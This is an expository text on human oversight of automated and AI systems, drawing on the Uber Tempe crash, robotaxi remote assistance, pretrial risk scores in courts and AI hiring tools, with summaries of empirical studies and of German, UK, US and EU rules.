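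Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. She developed it from several well-known accidents and their media coverage. The Tempe crash looks like a clear example, since the only person convicted was an employee who had no say in the software, the braking limits or the staffing.

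However, an operator with little control over how a system behaves may still be able to stop it from doing harm. The operator could not make the software recognise a pedestrian, but she could brake. She had several seconds to do so, and the NTSB considers it likely that she would have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had been attentive. People who hold her partly responsible are therefore not misattributing responsibility. In terms of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, she had the causal power to prevent the crash, and she lacked knowledge of the danger mainly because she wasn't looking.

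*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. In Tempe, the operator needed to pay attention for the whole shift, not respond instantly. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving. Most people probably couldn't keep watching a car that drives itself well for that long, and an employer who asks them to should expect some to fail. Uber had evidence of this because it had already caught 18 operators failing.

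The idea of a moral crumple zone describes how blame was distributed better than it describes the verdict on the operator. She would probably have prevented the death if she had been paying attention, and Volvo's braking system probably would have too if it had been active. Someone who mentions only her phone leaves out decisions Uber made calmly, months in advance, that affected every car in its fleet. The prosecutors' finding doesn't settle how much Uber contributed, because a company can make a death more likely without committing a crime a prosecutor can prove.

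The crash would have fit Elish's definition more fully if the operator had been watching the road and Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked van one second before the impact. The operator would have had the same controls and duties, but no time to act. If prosecutors had charged her because it was her job to intervene, she would have been blamed for a crash she couldn't prevent.

### A supervisor who is not in the car

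Robotaxi companies now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and office staff help cars that get stuck. Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar considered a person who oversees a fleet within a certain area. She does not watch the vehicles continuously. The vehicles refer critical situations to her, which interrupts whatever else she is doing, and make time-critical decisions themselves. She can change a route, send a response team or put a vehicle into a safe state. Passengers can intervene only by contacting her.

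This arrangement avoids the tedium of the safety operator's job, because the supervisor looks at a vehicle only when there is something to decide. But she starts without situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening around the vehicle, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The operator in Tempe could have had this by looking through the windscreen, whereas the remote supervisor has to build it up from camera pictures and data in the middle of another task.

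Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van and sends a remote supervisor a request to cross the centre line to pass. The supervisor has just been talking to a passenger in another car. The pictures show an empty lane, but she did not see the child who ran behind the van ten seconds earlier. An operator on board might have seen the child and would know to wait. The car is blocking traffic, so the supervisor has no time to prepare the way Bainbridge's operators could before their shift.

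The working group suggested telling her, before she takes over, the vehicle's type and location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action, perhaps as a list. A list would save time, but it could mislead her if the software that wrote it had also missed the child, because it would offer only "pass on the left" and "take another route", and she would have to think of waiting herself.

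The group also asked whether a vehicle has a safe state at all, and whether the supervisor can always enforce it. Stopping is safe for a car that can pull over on a quiet street, but much less safe in a tunnel, on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway, and a car that stops safely for its passengers may block an ambulance. A car that stops where other drivers don't expect it also risks being hit from behind. Of 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, the NTSB counted 25 in which another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though the figures don't show whether the test cars had braked unexpectedly.

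The supervisor can't enforce a safe state if the connection fails, so the car has to reach one by itself. It also has to recognise when it needs help. In Tempe the software had no reason to call anyone until 1.2 seconds before the impact, because it had predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way. A remote supervisor who waited for requests would have learned of the danger too late to act. Someone therefore has to look for mistakes that vehicles make without asking for help, for example by reviewing recordings of near misses.

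### Seventy assistants for 3,000 robotaxis

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use such staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, summarises their answers. Markey is a critic of the industry, and the report's tone reflects this, but most of its facts come from the companies.

All seven companies use remote assistants, who advise the driving system or approve what it proposes but generally don't steer or brake. Tesla's staff, however, can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. None of the companies would disclose how often the assistants help.

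Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which the companies did not disclose. If all the cars were in service and each needed one minute of help an hour, about 50 of the 70 assistants would be busy on average. If each needed two minutes, Waymo would need about 100 assistants. Demand could also far exceed the average at times. For example, if a power cut switched off a district's traffic lights, hundreds of cars might request help at once, and somebody would have to decide which to help first.

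Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. None of the other six companies employs assistants abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers this risky, partly because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. These are the one-way figures the companies gave:

| Company | Usual latency | Worst case, where given |
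|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 milliseconds | |
| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 milliseconds | |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it | |
| Zoox | | 333 milliseconds |

At 45 mph, a car travels five metres in 250 milliseconds and ten metres in 500, so with a delay, an assistant may be looking at a place the car has already left. Research cited in the report suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. There is no comparable threshold for remote advice, and the delay matters much less if the car is stationary while it waits for an answer. Several companies said that their cars are designed to stop, typically at the side of the road, if they can't reach an assistant in time. According to the report, this assumes that the car can reach the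 roadside without help.

The companies also said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report describes an incident in which, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information. It is not clear from the report whether the assistant had an American licence or saw outdated pictures, so the incident can't be attributed to either. It does show that the car and the assistant can fail together, since the car requested help because its system was uncertain and then did not reject the wrong answer.

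It is debatable whether these assistants are overseers. In a statement quoted in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo says that they "are not passively monitoring" vehicles to identify when to intervene. The driving system contacts them. Gaube and colleagues consider monitoring part of oversight, and someone who only answers questions does not monitor. If the car can't proceed without an assistant's answer, the assistant is a gate in Baum and Laux's terms, and they would say that she is taking part in the driving, not overseeing it. Waymo's description supports its claim that the cars drive themselves, but it also means the 70 assistants can't catch a mistake when the driving system has high confidence and doesn't contact them.

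The report found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has asked NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to investigate and is working on legislation. Another member of Congress has asked the Department of Transportation to examine Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines.

### Whom the law makes responsible

Germany and the United Kingdom have written the remote role into law in different ways. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas. The supervisor is a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes, for instance when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but must respond when the vehicle signals a problem and contact the passengers if it has stopped in what the law calls a minimal-risk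 condition. The law also requires the vehicle to refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, a safeguard that American companies say they have built in.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must make sure that someone carries out these duties and must insure the supervisor against liability. Naming a supervisor makes it clear who has to respond when the vehicle requests help. It also gives prosecutors an obvious person to charge if she responds wrongly, even if she was supervising 40 other vehicles at the time.

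The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the corresponding duty to an organisation. If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. The operator has to decide which employee monitors what, but it can't meet the duty by relying on staff who only respond to requests for help. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

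For cars with someone at the controls, the Act creates the role of "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company that obtained the car's authorisation is responsible instead. This immunity protects the person most likely to become a moral crumple zone. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and if the car asks her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving after a set period. The immunity would not cover a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which requires constant supervision, because British law would not treat the car as driving itself. In the US, Billeaud reports that prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and two people died.

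The immunity would not have helped the operator in Tempe, because under the Act a vehicle does not travel autonomously while someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Uber had hired her to do that, so British law would probably have treated her as a driver. A user-in-charge may look away until the car alerts her, and the law protects her if it crashes before then. A safety operator has to watch all the time, which people do badly, and is liable as a driver when she fails.

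## Who oversees AI in court decisions, and when?

A judge usually has minutes or hours to decide on bail, far longer than the seconds a safety operator has to react. In many US courts, the judge receives a risk score, which is a prediction, based on past cases, of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Judges may also see these scores when they pass sentence or decide on parole.

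The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail hearings, is a typical example. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history but not race or gender. The judge gets a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for the risk of violent crime. A formula combines these with other considerations to produce a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore.

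### Is the judge also the overseer?

Baum and Laux give the example of a judge who uses a risk score when deciding whether to release or detain someone. They call her a human in the loop because there is no decision until she makes one. They also assume that she reasons separately from the system, weighing the score alongside the law and her own impression of the case. She is therefore both a user of the system and a necessary part of the decision.

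A judge may also correct the tool's errors. Suppose a defendant's score is high because he once missed a court date, and his lawyer shows that he was in hospital that day. If the judge disregards the score, she prevents a harm before it happens, as an overseer would. But Gaube and colleagues would call her an overseer only if the court has given her that job. The same applies to a radiologist who overrides a diagnostic tool. Even with that job, the judge sees only her own cases and can't change or switch off the tool.

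A court that does assign her creates role duality, since she would be judging a tool that she also relies on. Other people could oversee the tool instead, or at least supply evidence about it:

| Person | What she can detect | When | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | A fact about this defendant that the score leaves out | Before the decision | Depart from the score in this case |
| Defence lawyer | A wrong input, such as somebody else's conviction | Before the decision, if she sees the inputs | Argue, and appeal |
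| Appeal court | A judge who treated the score as decisive | Weeks or months later | Reverse the decision and set rules for later ones |
| Court administrator | Scores that have become less accurate, or that judges ignore | After many cases | Have the tool changed or withdrawn |
| Outside auditor | Different error rates for different groups | After many cases, if the court shares its data | Report |

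The defence lawyer has the strongest motive to find errors, but only those that hurt her client. If the tool gives him too low a score because it missed two of his convictions, she is unlikely to point that out. Appeal judges are more neutral, but they see only appealed cases, and they review the decision rather than the tool. Of the five, the court administrator best fits the definition of an overseer, provided the court gives her the job and the power to act.

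Overseers also watch a system's users, so the administrator would want to know how often each judge departs from the scores. A judge might see this as pressure to follow the scores, and courts protect judges from that kind of pressure. The benefits office doesn't have this problem. The administrator could report figures for the court as a whole, but that would hide the differences between judges, which can be large.

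The auditor needs a standard of fairness before she can find a disparity. Imagine two groups of 100 defendants. In both, 60% of the people whom a tool labels high-risk would commit a new crime, and so would 20% of the rest. If the tool labels 50 people high-risk in the first group and 20 in the second, it wrongly labels 20 of the 60 people in the first group who would not commit a new crime, but only eight of the 72 in the second. One auditor could call the tool fair because the label means the same thing in both groups, while another could call it unfair because the rate of wrong labels is three times as high in the first group. *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020), a law review note on risk scores at sentencing, analyses two competing definitions of fairness.

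### Laypeople with a risk score

Courts rely on the judge to notice when a score is wrong, whoever oversees the tool. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people can do this. They built a risk score from the records of 47,141 defendants whom US courts had released before trial, and recruited 554 people online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the score.

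Green and Chen rewarded accuracy with the formula 1 − (prediction − outcome)², in which the outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A perfect prediction earns 1 and a prediction of 50% always earns 0.75. They also counted false positives, using a predicted risk of 50% as the threshold.

| | Average reward | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
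| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw it beat it. Neither the people nor the score did very well. In the full dataset, 29.8% of defendants violated the terms. If the defendants in the experiment were similar, someone who answered "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79.

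Participants also could not tell how good the predictions were. Their ratings of the score's accuracy had no relation to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants, and those who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

The people who saw the score treated Black and white defendants differently. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its upward influence on their predictions was about a quarter stronger for Black defendants. Participants went above the score in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Once Green and Chen accounted for the defendant's record, race itself did not explain these higher predictions. Participants seem to have double-counted prior arrests and convictions, which the score already included and which Black defendants had more of on average.

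*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes a second experiment by Green and Chen, who varied how people saw and used the score and added a task about loans. Almost every variation made predictions more accurate. But in every variation, participants could not judge the score's accuracy or rely on it more when it was more accurate, and racial bias appeared.

The participants were not judges, and their answers did not decide whether anyone went to jail. Judges have legal training and more information, which could make them better at spotting a bad score, but only a study in a real court can show whether they are.

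### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of this kind. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every new case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them if the last digit of the case number was even, and did not get the printout if it was odd. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family.

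The judge could release people on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or require a cash deposit. In the first year's 1,891 cases, the judge chose a signature bond for 705 of 943 people without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. The printout had no substantial effect on racial differences in the decisions. It may have widened a gender gap by making the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but Imai and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive.

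The judge could still have made better choices about whom to release, even though the totals were nearly identical. To find out, researchers need to know how people who had to pay cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, which nobody observed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which works because people were assigned to the two groups at random. About the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble if released, so if the judge releases more of these people when given the printout, the number given unnecessary cash bail must fall by the same amount.

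In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, 494 of the 943 people (52.4%) whose cases had no printout got a signature bond and had no new crime recorded, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) with the printout. That suggests about 0.7 percentage points fewer unnecessary cash bails with the printout, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Using a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy, either overall or for white or non-white people separately.

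The judge went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about six percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the judge disagreed and found no sign that the printout helped the judge choose the right recommendations to reject.

They also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed every recommendation. It would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on substantially more people than the judge did, and it would have made more mistakes overall for non-white people. They estimate that the judge's decisions are clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

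The court could instead show judges the score only in cases where it helps. Under the best such rule that Ben-Michael and colleagues found, judges would see the score only for people with fairly high scores and a flag for violence, and the share of wrong decisions would fall by about one percentage point. These interim results come from one county and cover around 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

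### When judges depart from the score

The Dane County trial compares decisions made with and without a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead studies judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the US. Its data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

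A judge may override a risk score because she wants to release more people in general, or because she thinks the score is wrong about this person. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a hypothetical court that releases the same share of defendants but always chooses those with the lowest scores. If the people the judge releases are more likely to miss court or commit a crime than those the hypothetical court would release, she has overridden the score for the wrong people.

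The hypothetical court would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the city assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so more lenient judges had released similar people. Angelova and colleagues estimated how the detained people would have behaved from how those released people did.

They found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the scores, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which defendants' scores to override. The remaining 10% of judges beat the scores on both accuracy and fairness. The results were similar for defendants of different races.

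The successful judges overrode the scores about as often as the others, and for apparently similar defendants. They seem to have made better use of information the tool didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing that a different defendant had committed a violent crime while on release. The two groups didn't differ in experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

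The two results are compatible, even though the judge in Dane County looks better than the recommendations and most judges in the other city look worse than the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with recommendations that called for cash bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed, so leniency alone couldn't improve the results. A judge who is worse than a tool at ranking defendants by risk can still detain fewer people needlessly if she releases more of them. The studies also involved different tools and judges.

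Allowing judges to override an AI's recommendations doesn't ensure that they do so well. To identify the judges who do, a court administrator would need data on outcomes for each judge, not just a count of overrides. Judges have more reason to resist this kind of monitoring than any other.

### Why a needless detention stays hidden

If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, she will probably hear about it, and so may the newspapers. But she can't find out whether someone she detained would have come back to court and harmed nobody. The benefits office at least receives complaints from people it has wrongly refused. A detained defendant may complain too, but he can't prove what he would have done if released.

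The outcomes the judge does see can mislead her. Among people in Dane County whose judge hadn't seen the printout, 30% of those on a signature bond had a new crime recorded, compared with 13% of those with the highest cash bonds. Cash bail may have prevented crime, or many of the people with the highest bonds may have posed little risk in the first place. Some of them paid and went home while others stayed in jail, and the judge can't tell from these figures what either group would have done on a signature bond.

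A judge who learns mainly from bad releases has a reason to become stricter. A lenient recommendation can counter this because she can point to it if a release goes wrong. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even where the risk predictions had not. The result fits the idea that judges fear mistakes less when they share responsibility with a tool.

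Kentucky's judges did not consistently follow the tool, though. The state made risk scores compulsory in 2011, and the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants. According to research that Green and Chen summarise in their first paper, the share actually released this way rose only to 35% and then fell back. That research found no effect on racial disparities, but a later analysis cited in their second paper found that the scores had increased them.

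### More time, but no independent check

More time per file would make the benefits clerk a better overseer. A judge may already have that time, although many bail courts are too busy. Extra time helps most when the overseer can look up the right answer. The clerk can open the medical certificate and see that the system misread it, but no document in a judge's file shows whether the defendant will commit a crime.

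A judge who thinks longer about a case can even end up repeating what the tool has done. If she sees a high score and then reads the defendant's convictions, she may feel that they confirm the score, when the score is high because of them. To check the score, she needs information from outside that record, such as the hospital letter.

Some judges may turn to a risk score after they have made up their minds. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a 2025 study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, selectively invoked scores to justify punitive decisions. A judge who does this isn't checking the tool, even though she is hardly following it.

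Judges could note their decision before seeing the score, as the benefits office could ask of its caseworkers. The court would then learn where the two differ, but not which of them is right. To find out whether the score improves decisions overall, an administrator could copy the Dane County design and withhold the score in a randomly chosen half of cases. She would not need to know who was right in any single case. The Dane County study still left considerable uncertainty after 1,891 cases, so a small court might have to wait years for an answer.

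### Judges and generative AI

Ben-Michael and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3, recommend bail or release from the same information as the PSA. The model was harsher than the judge in every group they examined and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on substantially more people. Llama 3 is now old, and the judge had information it lacked, so we can infer little from this result about what current models could do with a full case file.

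Judges and their staff are more likely to use such models for research and drafting. In October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged that staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity to prepare orders that contained serious errors. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew or replaced the orders.

AI drafting is in one respect easier to oversee than a risk score, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes that a quotation is false. It is harder to notice when a draft cites real cases but leaves out the strongest argument for one side. A judge who reads the draft first may struggle to think of that argument herself, because the draft has already organised the case for her.

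### What the rules require

The leading American decision is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after the trial judge mentioned, among other reasons, that a tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk. He objected that he couldn't examine how COMPAS weighed his answers and record, because its maker treated this as a trade secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also include a warning to judges about its weaknesses, including its secrecy and the concern that it may rate minority offenders too high.

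Under *Loomis*, the judge oversees the use of the score at sentencing and must not let it decide the sentence. She can comply by listing other reasons even if the score was what persuaded her, and an appeal court would struggle to tell whether it was. The court also required warnings that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change, but it did not say who should do the monitoring.

The EU AI Act comes closer to covering that work. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, are excluded. A risk score for judges would probably count as high-risk, and its provider could not claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the score profiles people. From December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to such a system,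 so the court, or whichever authority deploys it, will have to appoint overseers and may choose the judge as one.

A recital adds that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. A court that shows a judge signed the decision satisfies the recital, but not necessarily Article 14.

Recent guidance for courts mostly concerns generative AI. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI and tells users to verify what it produces. The judiciary of England and Wales, which updated its guidance in October 2025, holds judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. Both sets of guidance make the person using the tool responsible for checking each output before relying on it.

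Making the judge responsible works reasonably well for a draft order, because she can look up every case it cites. She has no comparable way to check a risk score, even if she is responsible for it. An administrator with records of a few thousand past cases could find out whether the scores are any good, but neither set of guidance was written for administrators.

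## Who oversees AI in hiring, and when?

A judge who uses a risk score still decides every case herself, but a recruiter may open only the first 100 of 1,000 applications that an AI system has ranked. If the system wrongly ranks someone near the bottom, nobody who could correct the mistake will see the application.

Suppose a logistics company receives 1,000 applications for shift planner jobs. One comes from a woman who planned shifts for eight years and then spent two years caring for her father. The company's AI system compares each CV with the job description, marks down gaps in employment and ranks her 340th.

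### One application, six chances to step in

| Point | Who could step in | What that person could still change for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of criteria | The hiring manager or the provider's developer | Her rank, which might be 60th without the rule about gaps |
| Ranking | A technician who monitors the system | Her rank, if the technician stops the system before the recruiter uses the list |
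| Shortlist | The recruiter | Her place on the shortlist, if the recruiter reads beyond the first 100 |
| Rejection | A colleague who checks some rejections before the emails go out | Her rejection, if her file is among those checked |
| Complaint | A human resources (HR) officer | The decision, if a job is still open |
| Yearly audit | An outside auditor | Usually nothing, though later applicants may benefit |

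Most employers would say that the recruiter oversees the system. At 45 seconds per CV, she needs 75 minutes to read the 100 ranked highest and 12 and a half hours to read all 1,000. If she reads only the first 100, she will notice an unsuitable person near the top but miss a suitable one in 340th place. She checks only the people the system favoured, unlike a benefits clerk who checks only refusals.

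As in the benefits office, a colleague could check a random sample of the other 900 CVs. Reading 50 takes less than 40 minutes, but the sample will probably miss the woman in 340th place. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

Complaints are a weaker safeguard in hiring than in the benefits office, because a rejected applicant has no right to the job and usually doesn't know who else applied or why the company chose someone else.

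### The recruiter and the overseer

The recruiter is a user of the ranking. If she happens to read the carer's CV and adds the carer to the shortlist, she corrects the result for one applicant, but the rule about gaps still applies to everyone else. She becomes an overseer only if the company assigns her to look for the system's failures.

Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar discussed platforms that match applicants to jobs. The working group placed oversight at two levels: reviewing individual matches and monitoring how well the algorithm performs overall. It linked these levels to different risks, since one bad match may harm a single applicant, while discrimination over a long period may harm a whole group of people. Overseers could find failures through automatic thresholds or manual checks, then alert the decision-makers, have a task redone, or have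 the system retrained or redesigned.

The group wanted dashboards that combine both kinds of information, and it wanted each overseer's authority to be clear. At the logistics company, the recruiter could review individual matches while the technician monitored overall performance. The technician would need authority to suspend the ranking if she found it disadvantaged women.

### Why no single file shows discrimination

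Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the logistics company, 250 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified, and everyone on the shortlist is qualified:

| | Men | Women | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | |
| On the shortlist | 60 | 40 | |
| Selection rate, all applicants | 12% | 8% | 67% |
| Selection rate, qualified applicants | 24% | 20% | 83% |

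At the men's rate of 12%, 60 women would have been on the shortlist instead of 40, but nobody can tell which of the 460 rejected women would have been the other 20. Most of the 460 would have been rejected anyway, as 440 men were, and each file contains a plausible reason for the rejection. A recruiter who compared a woman and a man with the same two-year gap might find that the system had treated them identically, even though the rule about gaps works against women if more of them have gaps.

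The last column divides the women's selection rate by the men's. Kaya and Bogers (2026) explain in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that people often judge this ratio by the "80% rule" from US employment guidelines. Under this rule, a ratio below 80% is unacceptable, while a higher one may be acceptable. Kaya and Bogers call it a rule of thumb that may not apply in the EU.

The company fails the 80% rule if an auditor counts all applicants but passes if she counts only qualified ones. Kaya and Bogers use the second comparison, which tests whether equally qualified people have the same chance. Its result depends on who defines "qualified". If the company treats a two-year gap as a lack of qualification, many of the women whom the gap rule harms drop out of the comparison, and the ratio looks better than it should.

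The pattern may not show in small numbers, as it didn't in a single day's refusals at the benefits office. An employer that hires a few people at a time therefore has to combine figures from many vacancies, or ask the provider for figures from several employers.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* cites an experiment in which about 60% of people shown a biased hiring algorithm did not recognise the bias, even when explicitly prompted to.

 

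*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore recommends training recruiters to recognise common failures, such as unstable scores or a system that rewards superficial features of a CV. This training could help recruiters review individual applications, but they would still need the selection rates to see a pattern like the one in the table.

### Two overseers who rely on each other

Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring case in an appendix to their framework. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of the AI system transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an interview in person, but she can ignore them.

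The system's known weakness is transcription. Poor audio causes errors in the transcript, and there are more of them if the applicant's first language isn't English. These errors can lower the score of someone who gave a good answer.

The appendix describes three layers of oversight. The hiring manager reviews individual applicants, using a tool that warns her about poor audio and faulty transcripts. If she distrusts a score, she ignores it and assesses the applicant herself. A technician monitors the system's overall performance, including several measures of fairness. Compliance officers decide whether reported problems are really matters of fairness. Both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring.

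In this case, Gaube and colleagues found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. They don't specify which two, but it could easily be the manager and the technician. Suppose the system mistranscribes 20% of one applicant's words. The manager sees the warning but assumes the technician would have stopped the system if its transcripts were unusable. The technician sees an average error rate of 4%, which is within the limit, and assumes managers deal with the exceptions. So neither acts, and the applicant keeps the low score.

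Gaube and colleagues conclude that the overseers need clearer roles and accountability. The appendix doesn't provide these, because it leaves decisions to each overseer's training, duties and discretion. An employer could provide them with a fixed rule. For example, if more than 10% of the words are wrong, the manager has to watch the video before she uses the score, and report the case. The technician then has to count the reports each month and check whether they mostly concern people with a particular accent.

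The rule would take time the manager may not have. She is also responsible for filling the job quickly, and the appendix lists the large number of applicants and the limited time for oversight among the risks.

### When the advice is wrong

Several experiments have tested how well people correct a hiring system's advice on individual applicants. Cecil and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five of them with 1,403 people in total. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. Each read 16 CVs and checked them against fixed criteria, which half of the applicants met. Some participants decided alone, while others received advice that was right three times out of four. The table shows how often they judged an applicant correctly:

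| Participants | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students, 45 seconds per CV | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| 242 HR employees, 45 seconds per CV | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| 328 students, 60 seconds per CV | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| 143 students, no time limit | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| 320 students, simpler explanations | 72% | 77% | 63% |

Correct advice raised the HR employees' accuracy by about three percentage points, but wrong advice lowered it by 12, so advice of this quality left them no better off than deciding alone. If they reacted the same way to a more accurate system, it would have to be right about four times out of five before it helped them. They would have done better to follow the advice every time, because it was right in 75% of cases.

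In the first two experiments, Cecil and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. The stated source made little difference, especially to the HR employees. People seem to have trouble dismissing wrong advice from any source, not just AI.

The other three experiments tested whether explanations help. In two, some participants saw a heatmap that coloured words in the CV by how much they mattered to the AI's prediction. In the last, bars showed how far the applicant met each criterion. If every bar was green and the AI still called the applicant unsuitable, the advice was probably wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, and removing the time limit didn't change this. The bars made participants more confident when the advice was wrong, which might mean that some had spotted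 the error, but their decisions were no more accurate.

Participants rated wrong advice somewhat lower than correct advice on average, so some of them noticed errors. Those who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as correct advice. Participants had nothing at stake, so real recruiters might take more care. But the task was easier than real recruitment in one respect, because the criteria were fixed and each CV had a right answer.

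Cecil and colleagues suggest showing advice only when the system is sufficiently certain, though recruiters could still follow its confident errors.

### Professionals with a biased adviser

Cecil and colleagues studied errors that a careful reader could find in the CV. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on discrimination, run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

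The applicants were 528 people who had already done a task, which in the hiring version was to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each HR professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well. The banking professionals chose borrowers in a similar way and earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

One group decided without AI. A second group had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

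The warning didn't make the professionals more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, although they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Even this weak influence changed the overall pattern of discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The participants' own preferences mattered about equally in all three groups, so the AI neither suppressed nor amplified them.

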